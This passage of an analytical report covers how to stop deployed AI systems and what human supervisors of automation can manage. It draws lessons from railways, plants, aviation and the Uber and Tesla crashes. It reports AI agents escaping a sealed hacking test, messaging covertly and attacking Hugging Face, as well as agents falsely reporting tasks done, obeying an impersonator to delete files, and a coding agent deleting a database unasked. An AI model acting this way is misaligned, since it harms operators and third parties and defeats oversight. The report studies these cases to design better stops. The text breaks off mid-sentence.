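Washington's transit authority at first didn't publicise these buttons because it feared that pranksters would use them and make riders fall. It put up signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. Deployers of AI must also decide whether to publicise their stop controls, and where a short pause is harmless, they should tell everyone nearby that they may pause the system. For example, a customer service clerk should know that they may pause an agent that is paying absurd refunds.

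A chemical plant is different because an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a set order, and automatic systems bring it to a safe state if a reading crosses a threshold. US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other employees who see a danger may refuse to do the work, but that doesn't stop the plant. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California changed its refinery rules so that any employee may recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

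Qualified people can still misread the evidence. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with condensed water, and a release of toxic methyl mercaptan killed four workers. California's split between recommending and ordering would suit an AI system that is dangerous to switch off, such as a hospital's risk model. Any nurse could recommend a halt, and the senior doctor on duty would have to accept or reject the recommendation and record why.

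On a railway, stopping one train can endanger the next, so authority to stop trains is divided among the crew, signallers and controllers. Passengers can pull an alarm, but on current trains the alarm applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform so people can leave safely.

That is a sensible design, but passengers may not know about it. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park, and passengers pulled the alarm. They couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Investigators found that fear had spread because the passengers "perceived little or no response". At Clapham Common ten years later, about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers left a train on their own in similar circumstances. Whoever receives a request to stop an AI system should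 likewise acknowledge it at once and say who is dealing with it. Otherwise a worried employee may disconnect a server halfway through a payment that an engineer was about to pause safely.

### Where to stop a deployed agent

Consider again the vendor whose agent decides refund requests for fifty online retailers. Suppose customers of one retailer have found an explanation that nearly always gets a refund, and are sharing it. The retailer normally receives 200 requests a week, but now receives 200 bogus ones an hour. Five parties could intervene.

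| Who acts | How | What keeps running | Whom it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Withdraws access to the model | The vendor's program, its scheduled tasks and any tool calls already sent | Every customer who loses the model, including users of unrelated products |
| System provider (the vendor) | Disables the product | Refunds and emails already waiting at other companies | All fifty retailers, unless the vendor can disable one at a time |
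| Deployer (the retailer) | Revokes the agent's credentials for its accounts | The agent itself, which may try another tool or credential | The retailer's honest customers, who have to wait |
| Cloud host | Cuts off the computing power | The model, work sent elsewhere and any copy on another server | Other firms that share the server; investigators, if logs disappear |
| Affected party, such as a parcel company flooded with tracking queries | Blocks the agent's traffic | Everything except access to that one company | Honest users whose queries come from the same source |

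None of these stops recovers money that has already left the retailer's account.

In this case the retailer should act, because the fault is at one retailer, which can revoke its own credentials without affecting anyone else's service. If the vendor had released a faulty update to all fifty retailers, the vendor would be the better choice. The model developer should withdraw the model only if the model itself is at fault and no narrower measure works.

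As in the Codex loop, the model only requests a refund, and a separate program carries it out. Perez points out that this program is conventional software, so a firm can stop the payment by closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model outputs. A stop should never depend on how the system responds to it.

One way to meet this requirement is to make stopping the default. The retailer could give the agent credentials that expire after 15 minutes unless a separate monitor renews them. The drawback is that a broken monitor would stop the agent even if the agent was working properly. An 1898 rule of London's Metropolitan Railway also made stopping the default. The guard of a stranded train laid small explosive charges on the track behind it, which went off under the wheels of the next train. The driver of that train had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a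 danger signal. Perez describes proposals to build the same principle into AI processors, which would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator renewed their authorisation.

A fault that involves several firms must be stopped in several places, and voluntary cooperation may not be enough to arrange this. To contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008, antivirus companies had to work with internet service providers and the registries that manage domain names. One participant later said that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Firms that share an agent can avoid this weakness by writing the order of a shutdown into their contracts.

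### A shutdown order for the refund agent

It is 2:15 on a Sunday morning, and the retailer is losing about $10,000 an hour in refunds averaging $50 each. Its payment company sends refunds in hourly batches, and the 3:00 batch will include 150 of them, worth $7,500.

| Step | Who does it | What they do | How they check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Block new actions | Retailer's duty manager | Sets the payment account to refuse new refunds | Try a refund of one cent |
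| 2. Revoke credentials | Duty manager, with the vendor's engineer | Cancel the agent's keys for payments, email and order records | Try each old key |
| 3. Cancel queued work | Duty manager for payments; engineer for scheduled tasks | Hold the 3:00 batch; delete the agent's timers | Look at both queues again after 3:00 |
| 4. Preserve logs | Vendor, model developer and payment company | Copy prompts, tool calls and payments to storage the agent can't change | Have a second person open the copies |
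| 5. Repair effects | Retailer | Review each refund, recover what it can and answer waiting customers | Compare the result with the bank statement |

Blocking the account comes first because it takes one setting and is easy to reverse. Finding and cancelling every key might take half an hour, and leaving the account open that long would lose another $5,000. But if the manager stopped after the second step, up to $7,500 would still be lost at 3:00, because the payment company already has the refund instructions. EU rules require trading firms to have a kill function that cancels unexecuted orders for the same reason. The manager should hold the batch rather than delete it, since some of the refunds are probably genuine.

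Copying the logs can wait until the losses have stopped, as long as nobody wipes or restarts the server first. Perez warns that cutting the power may destroy logs that investigators need. If enough people are available, one of them can start copying the logs while others stop the losses.

The engineer has to look for timers because many agents don't need a person to start them. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing and attacking agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source program. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, and it can also run scheduled tasks in separate sessions, so closing the conversation would not end the agent's work. In several cases, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted the report. Every check in the table therefore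 uses the accounts and queues rather than asking the agent.

A halted system can still be dangerous. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. With no other locomotive running to supply the air brakes, their pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Regulators responded with new rules on securing parked trains.

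The AI Act requires a safe state without defining it, so each deployer has to work out its own. For the retailer, it means people deciding refunds. At six minutes each, the usual 200 weekly requests would take 20 hours, which existing staff could probably manage. A bank that receives 20,000 loan applications a week and needs half an hour for each would have to find 250 full-time staff. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while an AI system is off, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. The bank would then have to decide in advance which applications can't wait.

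### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents using fixed instructions. Perez resolved the models' disagreements under rules set in advance and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system.

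When a system was stopped, an institution was usually responsible. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, officials ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system worked in only 32 cases.

Perez also judged whether a stop had been feasible in the 972 incidents without one. In 340, somebody had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but 126 lacked the technology and 506 lacked the authority. By a gap in authority, Perez means that the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional power to use them or compel their use. One example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its critics documented inaccuracy and racial bias, but neither the courts that heard challenges nor anyone else halted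 it.

| Type of harm | Missing authority | Missing technology | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The pattern also reverses for systems that act over many steps with little supervision. Of the 35 such cases with something missing, 30 lacked the technology. Yet people stopped these systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems that only produce an output.

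The 80% figure should not be read as the chance that a harmful system will keep running, because a quiet and successful stop is less likely to reach the database. Perez also counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. After a security robot ran into a small child at a California shopping mall in 2016, the mall docked its robots within days, but the incident still counts as having no stop. A speed limit would do more good in such a case than a faster decision to halt, because a collision is over in a second.

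The figures for what was missing are less reliable. Before Perez resolved the two models' disagreements, they agreed on whether and how a stop had occurred in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. The models can also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five.

The instructions required the models to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a gap in authority. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases, and excluding those cases lowers the share of missing authority from 80% to 67%. The result for physical harm should also be interpreted with care, since 18 of the 51 cases without the technology involved chatbots, mostly through self-harm or medical advice.

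Even so, the difference between types of harm is too large for these problems to explain fully. A firm that uses AI to score or rank people can probably switch it off already, so it should start by naming the person who is allowed to do so. A firm that deploys agents or robots should first test whether its stop mechanism works.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to be sealed. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another, according to Perez, and 700 of them, trying to do better on the test, joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

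Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The company then closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible and confirmed that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity.

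Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, though. According to a later technical report by OpenAI, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the alert that led to OpenAI's own discovery of it came on 19 July. The hacking tests were still running then. OpenAI stopped them after the alert, and on 20 July it connected them with the intrusion at Hugging Face.

OpenAI had also had an earlier chance to stop, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity on its research network. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using a shared software service as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop. Their judgement was understandable, since suspicious activity is expected in a hacking test, but it shows why a test needs a written stopping condition before it begins, such as any contact between agents that are meant to be isolated.

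Hugging Face also ran into an overly broad block when it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Their safeguards rejected its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. A victim of an attack can't wait for a provider to grant an exception, so it needs to have a usable model or an agreed exemption beforehand.

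### When a stop goes too far

A month earlier, the US government had caused a much broader stop. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a letter directing it to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

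Anthropic disputed the evidence for the stop. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow way around the model's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government published no specific finding that would let outsiders judge these claims. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the method, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

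The order's effect went well beyond its stated target because Anthropic could not separate the users it covered from everyone else. A developer can comply with a narrow order without cutting off other users if it has already built controls that suspend a single account, country or type of request.

A firm can also use the Hand formula to decide whether to stop a system before it knows the cause of a suspected fault. The pause is the precaution, and the firm weighs its cost against the expected loss from letting the system run during the investigation. Suppose investigating the refund agent takes an hour. Leaving it on for that hour would cost $10,000 if the fault is real, and pausing it would cost $500 in staff time and annoyed customers. The retailer should pause the agent if the chance of a real fault is above 5%.

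If the vendor disabled the agent for all fifty retailers, the pause would cost $25,000. That would be too much for a fault at one retailer, even if the vendor were certain the fault existed. If the fault could affect all fifty, the possible loss would be $500,000, and a 5% chance of a fault would again be enough to justify the pause. The evidence needed to justify a stop therefore depends heavily on whether the stop is as broad as the fault.

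A US court applied similar reasoning to offshore drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon rig blew out in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. The court blocked this "blanket moratorium", criticising the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. But a regulator can't always inspect every rig before acting, and a broad stop is easier to defend when the machines share a design.

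Stop orders can also be fraudulent. In one case from *Agents of Chaos* that Perez discusses, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. On his instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him administrator privileges. Software outside the agent should therefore check who is giving the order and what that person may do.

This is compatible with the escalator's rule that anyone may press the button, provided that pressing it does little harm. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, a tolerable average of about 19 minutes each. The retailer could let any employee pause refunds for 30 minutes, which costs about $250, and require a verified manager to extend the pause. An emergency stop should never delete files or transfer privileges.

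Perez's proposals for public emergency orders would also make good contract terms for longer stops. The order should identify the activity to stop, give reasons, and expire after a short period unless somebody shows that it is still necessary. It should also set the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that they have been met, and anyone affected should be able to get a prompt review. Without an expiry date, a manager who fears liability for stopping a system too late has little reason to let it resume.

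### Conditions for restarting

Aviation has the clearest model for restarting a system. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, European regulators on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. The FAA's order took effect immediately, although aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. Nobody had yet established the cause, but both crashes involved the same new model, and every aircraft of that model had the same flight-control software.

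The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The investigations pointed to the software, to how it interacted with a sensor and the pilots, and to the way the FAA had certified it. The return therefore required new training and a regulatory review as well as a software change. The FAA lifted the ban in November 2020 with a directive that listed corrective actions for each aircraft to complete "before further flight". It had never set a date for the return. The test was whether the risk was gone, so the return did not depend on finishing the accident investigation. The FAA had used the same approach in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents until airlines modified the batteries.

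OpenAI's first response to its agents shows what can happen with a weaker test. On 5 July, a week after the on-call staff advised against a stop, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the shared software service. It took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It then blocked the known way in, restricted the requests agents could make, and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to leave each other messages. By 9 July, they had found another flaw and reached the internet.

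OpenAI had fixed the software flaw but not the behaviour that had exploited it. On-call staff had found the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about it or understand its significance. Whoever approves a restart should therefore see what every investigator has found. OpenAI was more careful after the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped all use and training of the main model involved, and now approves each workload separately before it resumes, with monitoring and network restrictions.

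The training also had a feedback loop, since the model that found the new way to leave messages had trained while agents could use the old message board. A restart can bring back a fault if the system's memory or training data still contain what it did while faulty. The retailer should remove the bogus claims from the refund agent's memory, and the vendor should keep them out of the next training set unless it labels them as mistakes.

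The retailer and the vendor could set out their restart conditions alongside the FAA's:

| Condition | Boeing 737 MAX | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | New software and training | Agent must verify the explanation against delivery records |
| Scope | Every aircraft | All fifty retailers, since the explanation may spread |
| Who checks | The FAA | Retailer's fraud team, on a test copy of the agent |
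| Proof | Corrective actions complete on each aircraft | Agent refuses all of 59 randomly chosen bogus requests |
| Return | No fixed date; each aircraft when ready | One request in ten, with a daily limit of $500 |

The test uses 59 requests because an agent that still approved 5% of such requests would have less than a 5% chance of refusing 59 in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Passing is good evidence that the repaired agent approves fewer than 5%. But the calculation assumes that future requests resemble the old ones, and customers who notice that an explanation no longer works will try others. If the agent fails again, the daily limit caps the retailer's loss at $500 before anyone has to make a decision.

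The fraud team should also test some honest requests, because an agent that refused everything would pass with 59 out of 59.

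## Human supervisors: what vehicle and aviation rules expect of them

Plans for stopping an AI system usually depend on a person, such as a duty manager who blocks an account or a doctor who accepts a request to halt. A firm that appoints such a person meets its duty only if the person can do the job in time with the information and powers the firm provides. Drivers and pilots have supervised automated machines for decades, so accident investigators, courts and legislators have had to decide what it is fair to expect of them.

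### What watching does to attention

People get worse at noticing rare events soon after they start watching for them. In a 1948 study, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

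Automation bias is a different problem, in which people follow a machine's advice despite better evidence in front of them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in 1999 with students on a simulated flight task. Everyone had accurate gauges, and half the students also had a computer that pointed out events. When the computer did not point out an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When it recommended a wrong action, they took it about 65% of the time.

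The bias can persist even after people see a machine perform badly. In a 2016 experiment that Htin cites, all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated fire, although half had watched it guide people badly a few minutes earlier. They were untrained people in an unfamiliar building, so the result may overstate how readily a professional supervisor would follow a machine.

Professionals can also trust automated systems too much. During trials of live face recognition in London, the system flagged 42 people as matching a police watchlist. Officers rejected 16 of the matches and judged the other 26 credible enough to act on, but only eight proved correct. The officers were clearly exercising some judgement, but they still accepted about three times as many matches as proved correct.

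### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents now provide much larger samples of people doing this kind of work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement, reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone is little evidence of inattention, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless.

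A test with known dangers is more informative. According to the software blog Hyrax, Anthropic showed human testers 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked 143 of them (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

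Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if customers let it run longer, and a tester has less to lose than a user whose own database is at risk. But even if real users were three times as attentive as the testers, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

Adding a person behind the classifier wouldn't help much either. The classifier missed 116 commands, or 11%. If a person caught 13.6% of those, the share missed would fall only to about 9.5%. Claude Code does return to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user can at least see from this that something unusual is happening, which isn't clear from an ordinary prompt.

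Experienced users are less likely than new users to approve each step an AI agent takes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. A summary by jc-aiwiki puts the share at over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. Those users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving everything to watching and stepping in, though the study can't show whether they step in at the right moments.

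People also appear to read plans more carefully than single commands. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch errors. Still, a deployer with limited human attention would probably do better to have people review one plan than fifty commands.

### Policies that assume the person will cope

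Even so, US policymakers are making a human in the loop their default safeguard for AI in government, according to Spatola (2026) in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*.

Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and sorted them by what they ask for:

| Approach | Policies | How an agency could comply without real oversight |
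|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | Have a clerk click "approve" |
| Stress that the official keeps discretion to overrule it | 14 | Leave the discretion unused |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Write its own definition of "meaningful" |

Green objects that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect of them. Green also argues that nominal oversight makes agencies more confident in adopting flawed algorithms and lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm. Green would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

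It would be reasonable to demand evidence from private firms too. A bank could use planted errors to test the credit officers who supervise its model, as the pricing vendor could test its checkers. If the officers catch 14 out of 100, the bank's approval procedure provides hardly any supervision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make human oversight possible and mentions automation bias, but a test like this would show whether the oversight works.

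### The moral crumple zone

When supervision fails, the supervisor often gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who may have had little control over the system.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps that had started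 automatically, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made it worse. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running. The control room's designers had also left the operators with misleading information.

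Some supervisors face blame whatever they do. Htin describes social workers who use algorithms to assess risks to children. They can be blamed for ignoring the data if they overrule the algorithm and a child is harmed, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Supervisors in that position have the power to overrule the system but a strong personal reason not to.

### What makes a pilot's authority workable

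US aviation rules give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft and direct responsibility for its operation, with no exception for flying on autopilot. In an emergency, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as the emergency requires. A law can put about this much responsibility on one supervisor and no more, and the arrangement works reasonably well because many other rules support it.

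The autopilot must have a quick disconnect control within easy reach of each pilot. When the autopilot disengages, it must give a warning that each pilot can see and hear and that can't be confused with other cockpit warnings. Designers must also rank alerts by urgency. Pilots must notice both warnings and cautions immediately, but they can respond to a caution later, while a warning requires immediate action.

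Other rules protect the crew's attention. Airline pilots may do only safety-related tasks during taxi, take-off and landing, and generally below 10,000 feet. One pilot flies while the other has a formal duty to monitor. A crew of two may fly for at most eight or nine hours, depending on when they start. Captains have a check or simulator training about every six months, so they practise failures they may never meet in service.

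Air France Flight 447 shows what can happen when part of this support is missing. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The stall warning also misled the crew, because it stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computer to treat as valid and came back when they correctly lowered the nose.

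US airlines must now train pilots to handle a loss of reliable airspeed readings, and regulators required new pilot training before the 737 MAX could fly again. Htin concludes that pilots need to train for such failures from the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in Indonesia, in which the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots didn't notice the uneven engine thrust in time. Htin argues that a deployer should likewise have to train its staff on how an AI system fails, and that a hospital would be negligent if it never ran a simulation in which its diagnostic model was wrong.

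The comparison with aviation has limits because a pilot at cruising altitude often has minutes to work out what is wrong, while a driver may have two seconds. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

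The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's radar first detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | The software kept changing its classification of her, and never settled on a pedestrian |
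| 1.2 seconds | It recognised an emergency, but its design held back any reaction for one second |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounded an alert and began to slow down |

An alert 0.2 seconds before impact is useless, since the car travels less than four metres in that time. At first detection, the car was still more than 100 metres from the point of impact. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked hard from 43 mph would have needed about 55 metres to stop.

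The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone throughout the trip. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The crash is therefore a less clear case of misplaced blame than Three Mile Island.

But the board also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its drivers ineffectively, and failing to address the complacency that automation causes. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. It had a camera pointed at the driver but rarely reviewed the recordings. The software didn't allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

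Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's family. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The NTSB had criticised both Vasquez and Uber, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges, although Uber could have made all its test cars safer.

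### Benavides v. Tesla

Two years after Vasquez's plea, a civil jury divided the blame for another crash between the driver and the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

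In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. McGee had already settled and wasn't a defendant. The figures in Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* show what the split means in money:

| Damages | Full amount | Tesla's part |
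|---|---|---|
| Compensation, Benavides's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation, Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | About $329 million | About $243 million |

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have blocked the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla checked attention by whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. By Tesla's own account, McGee had one hand on the wheel while he felt around for the phone with the other, so the check could show very little about where he was looking.

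Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that McGee alone had caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla also argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that cars designed to brake for roadside objects might brake for nothing and get hit from behind.

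These arguments are strong about the braking feature but weaker about the other two, because Cadillac had been selling a system since 2017 that tracked the driver's eyes with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. It is harder to say whether either feature would have stopped McGee, since a driver with his foot on the accelerator can still speed through a stop sign after Autopilot has switched off.

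What a firm tells supervisors about the job also affects how seriously they take it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers, in a caption, that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to be staged. Tesla told drivers in its manual to stay alert, but a driver who had seen the video had some reason to doubt that the warning was serious.

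Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would make them about $128 million and the total about $170 million. Tesla had reportedly refused to settle for $60 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, and the court seems not to have ruled by early December.

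The jury's percentages depend on the evidence in one case, and an appeals court may still reject them. But under this verdict, a manufacturer that relies on a human supervisor shares liability when the supervisor stops paying attention in a way the manufacturer could have foreseen.

### How Germany and Britain divide the duty

Germany and Britain have tried to divide these duties by law before a crash happens. Both laws distinguish between the company that builds the driving system, the firm that runs the vehicle, and the individual who may have to step in.

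| Role | Germany: Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021 | Britain: Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Manufacturer: assesses risks, protects the vehicle and its radio link from attack, offers training | Authorised self-driving entity: answers for how the vehicle drives itself |
| Firm that runs the vehicle | Keeper: maintains it and ensures that somebody carries out technical supervision | Licensed operator: oversees journeys that have no user-in-charge |
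| Individual | Technical supervisor: must be able to deactivate the vehicle and approve unusual manoeuvres | User-in-charge: sits in the vehicle and takes over when it properly asks |
| If nobody responds | Vehicle brings itself to a low-risk state, such as stopping at the roadside with its hazard lights on | Vehicle must deal with the situation safely |

In Germany, the supervisor works remotely and doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. The vehicle has to signal when it needs a decision, early enough for the supervisor to make it, and has to stop safely by itself if it can't continue lawfully. This is a much more reasonable job than Vasquez's. A 2022 regulation requires the supervisor to have technical qualifications as well as a driving licence.

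In Britain, the user-in-charge commits no offence for how the vehicle drives itself. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that the manufacturer or software developer is responsible for that. Responsibility can return to the user, but only after adequate time or warning. Users remain responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. Under a separate British law from 2018, the insurer compensates victims first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, so victims don't have to wait while the firms dispute liability.

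Germany's law has been in force since July 2021, while Britain's depends on further regulations. As of June 2025, the British government planned to pilot driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and implement the law fully in the second half of 2027.

Interface's policy brief proposes a similar scheme for AI agents, with five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at the lowest two levels, and developers and providers would bear most of it at the highest. The approach is sensible, but an agent's level is harder to establish than a car's. British law depends on a recorded moment when the vehicle prompts the user to take over. A coding agent may request permission to rename a file and then, as at PocketOS, delete a database without permission. The division of liability for agents would therefore have to depend on who controlled the particular action, and the log would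 have to show whether anyone had a real chance to refuse it.

### Five conditions for appointing a person

The accidents and the rules suggest that a supervisor needs five conditions. Each depends mainly on a firm that can provide it.

| Condition | How to check it | Where it was missing | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | An alert leaves enough time for a person who was doing something else | Tempe: 0.2 seconds | System provider |
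| Information | The screen shows the system's real state | Three Mile Island: no direct reading of the water level | System provider |
| Authority | The person may stop the system without permission, and without punishment for an honest mistake | Child welfare: blame either way | Deployer |
| Training | The person has recently practised this kind of failure | Air France 447: little practice at high altitude | Deployer, with material from the provider |
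| Manageable load | Alerts rarely have to wait | A duty manager with too many agents | Deployer |

If a condition is missing, the duty should stay with the firm that could have provided it. For example, if a vendor's alert arrives too late for any human to act on, the vendor, not the retailer's manager, is responsible for the failure to supervise the agent. If the alert arrives in time but the retailer has told its night staff never to pause sales, the retailer is responsible.

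A supervisor who has all five and still watches television is at fault. The firm should still check from time to time that its supervisors are working. Uber could have done this with the camera it already had.

### How many systems can one person supervise?

The load can be calculated. If one person supervises N systems, each system raises a alerts an hour, and each alert takes m minutes on average, then the share of time the person is busy is

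ρ = N × a × m / 60

Suppose the vendor with fifty retailers sets up a control room for its refund agents. If each agent raises one alert every two hours and each alert takes six minutes to deal with, one person could in theory handle 20 agents, but only by working every minute of the shift.

In practice, alerts arrive at random and some take longer than others, so they queue. A standard queueing formula gives the share of alerts that wait longer than t minutes before the supervisor even looks at them:

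P(wait > t) = ρ × e^(−(1 − ρ) × t / m)

If the vendor wants somebody to start on every alert within five minutes, the results are these:

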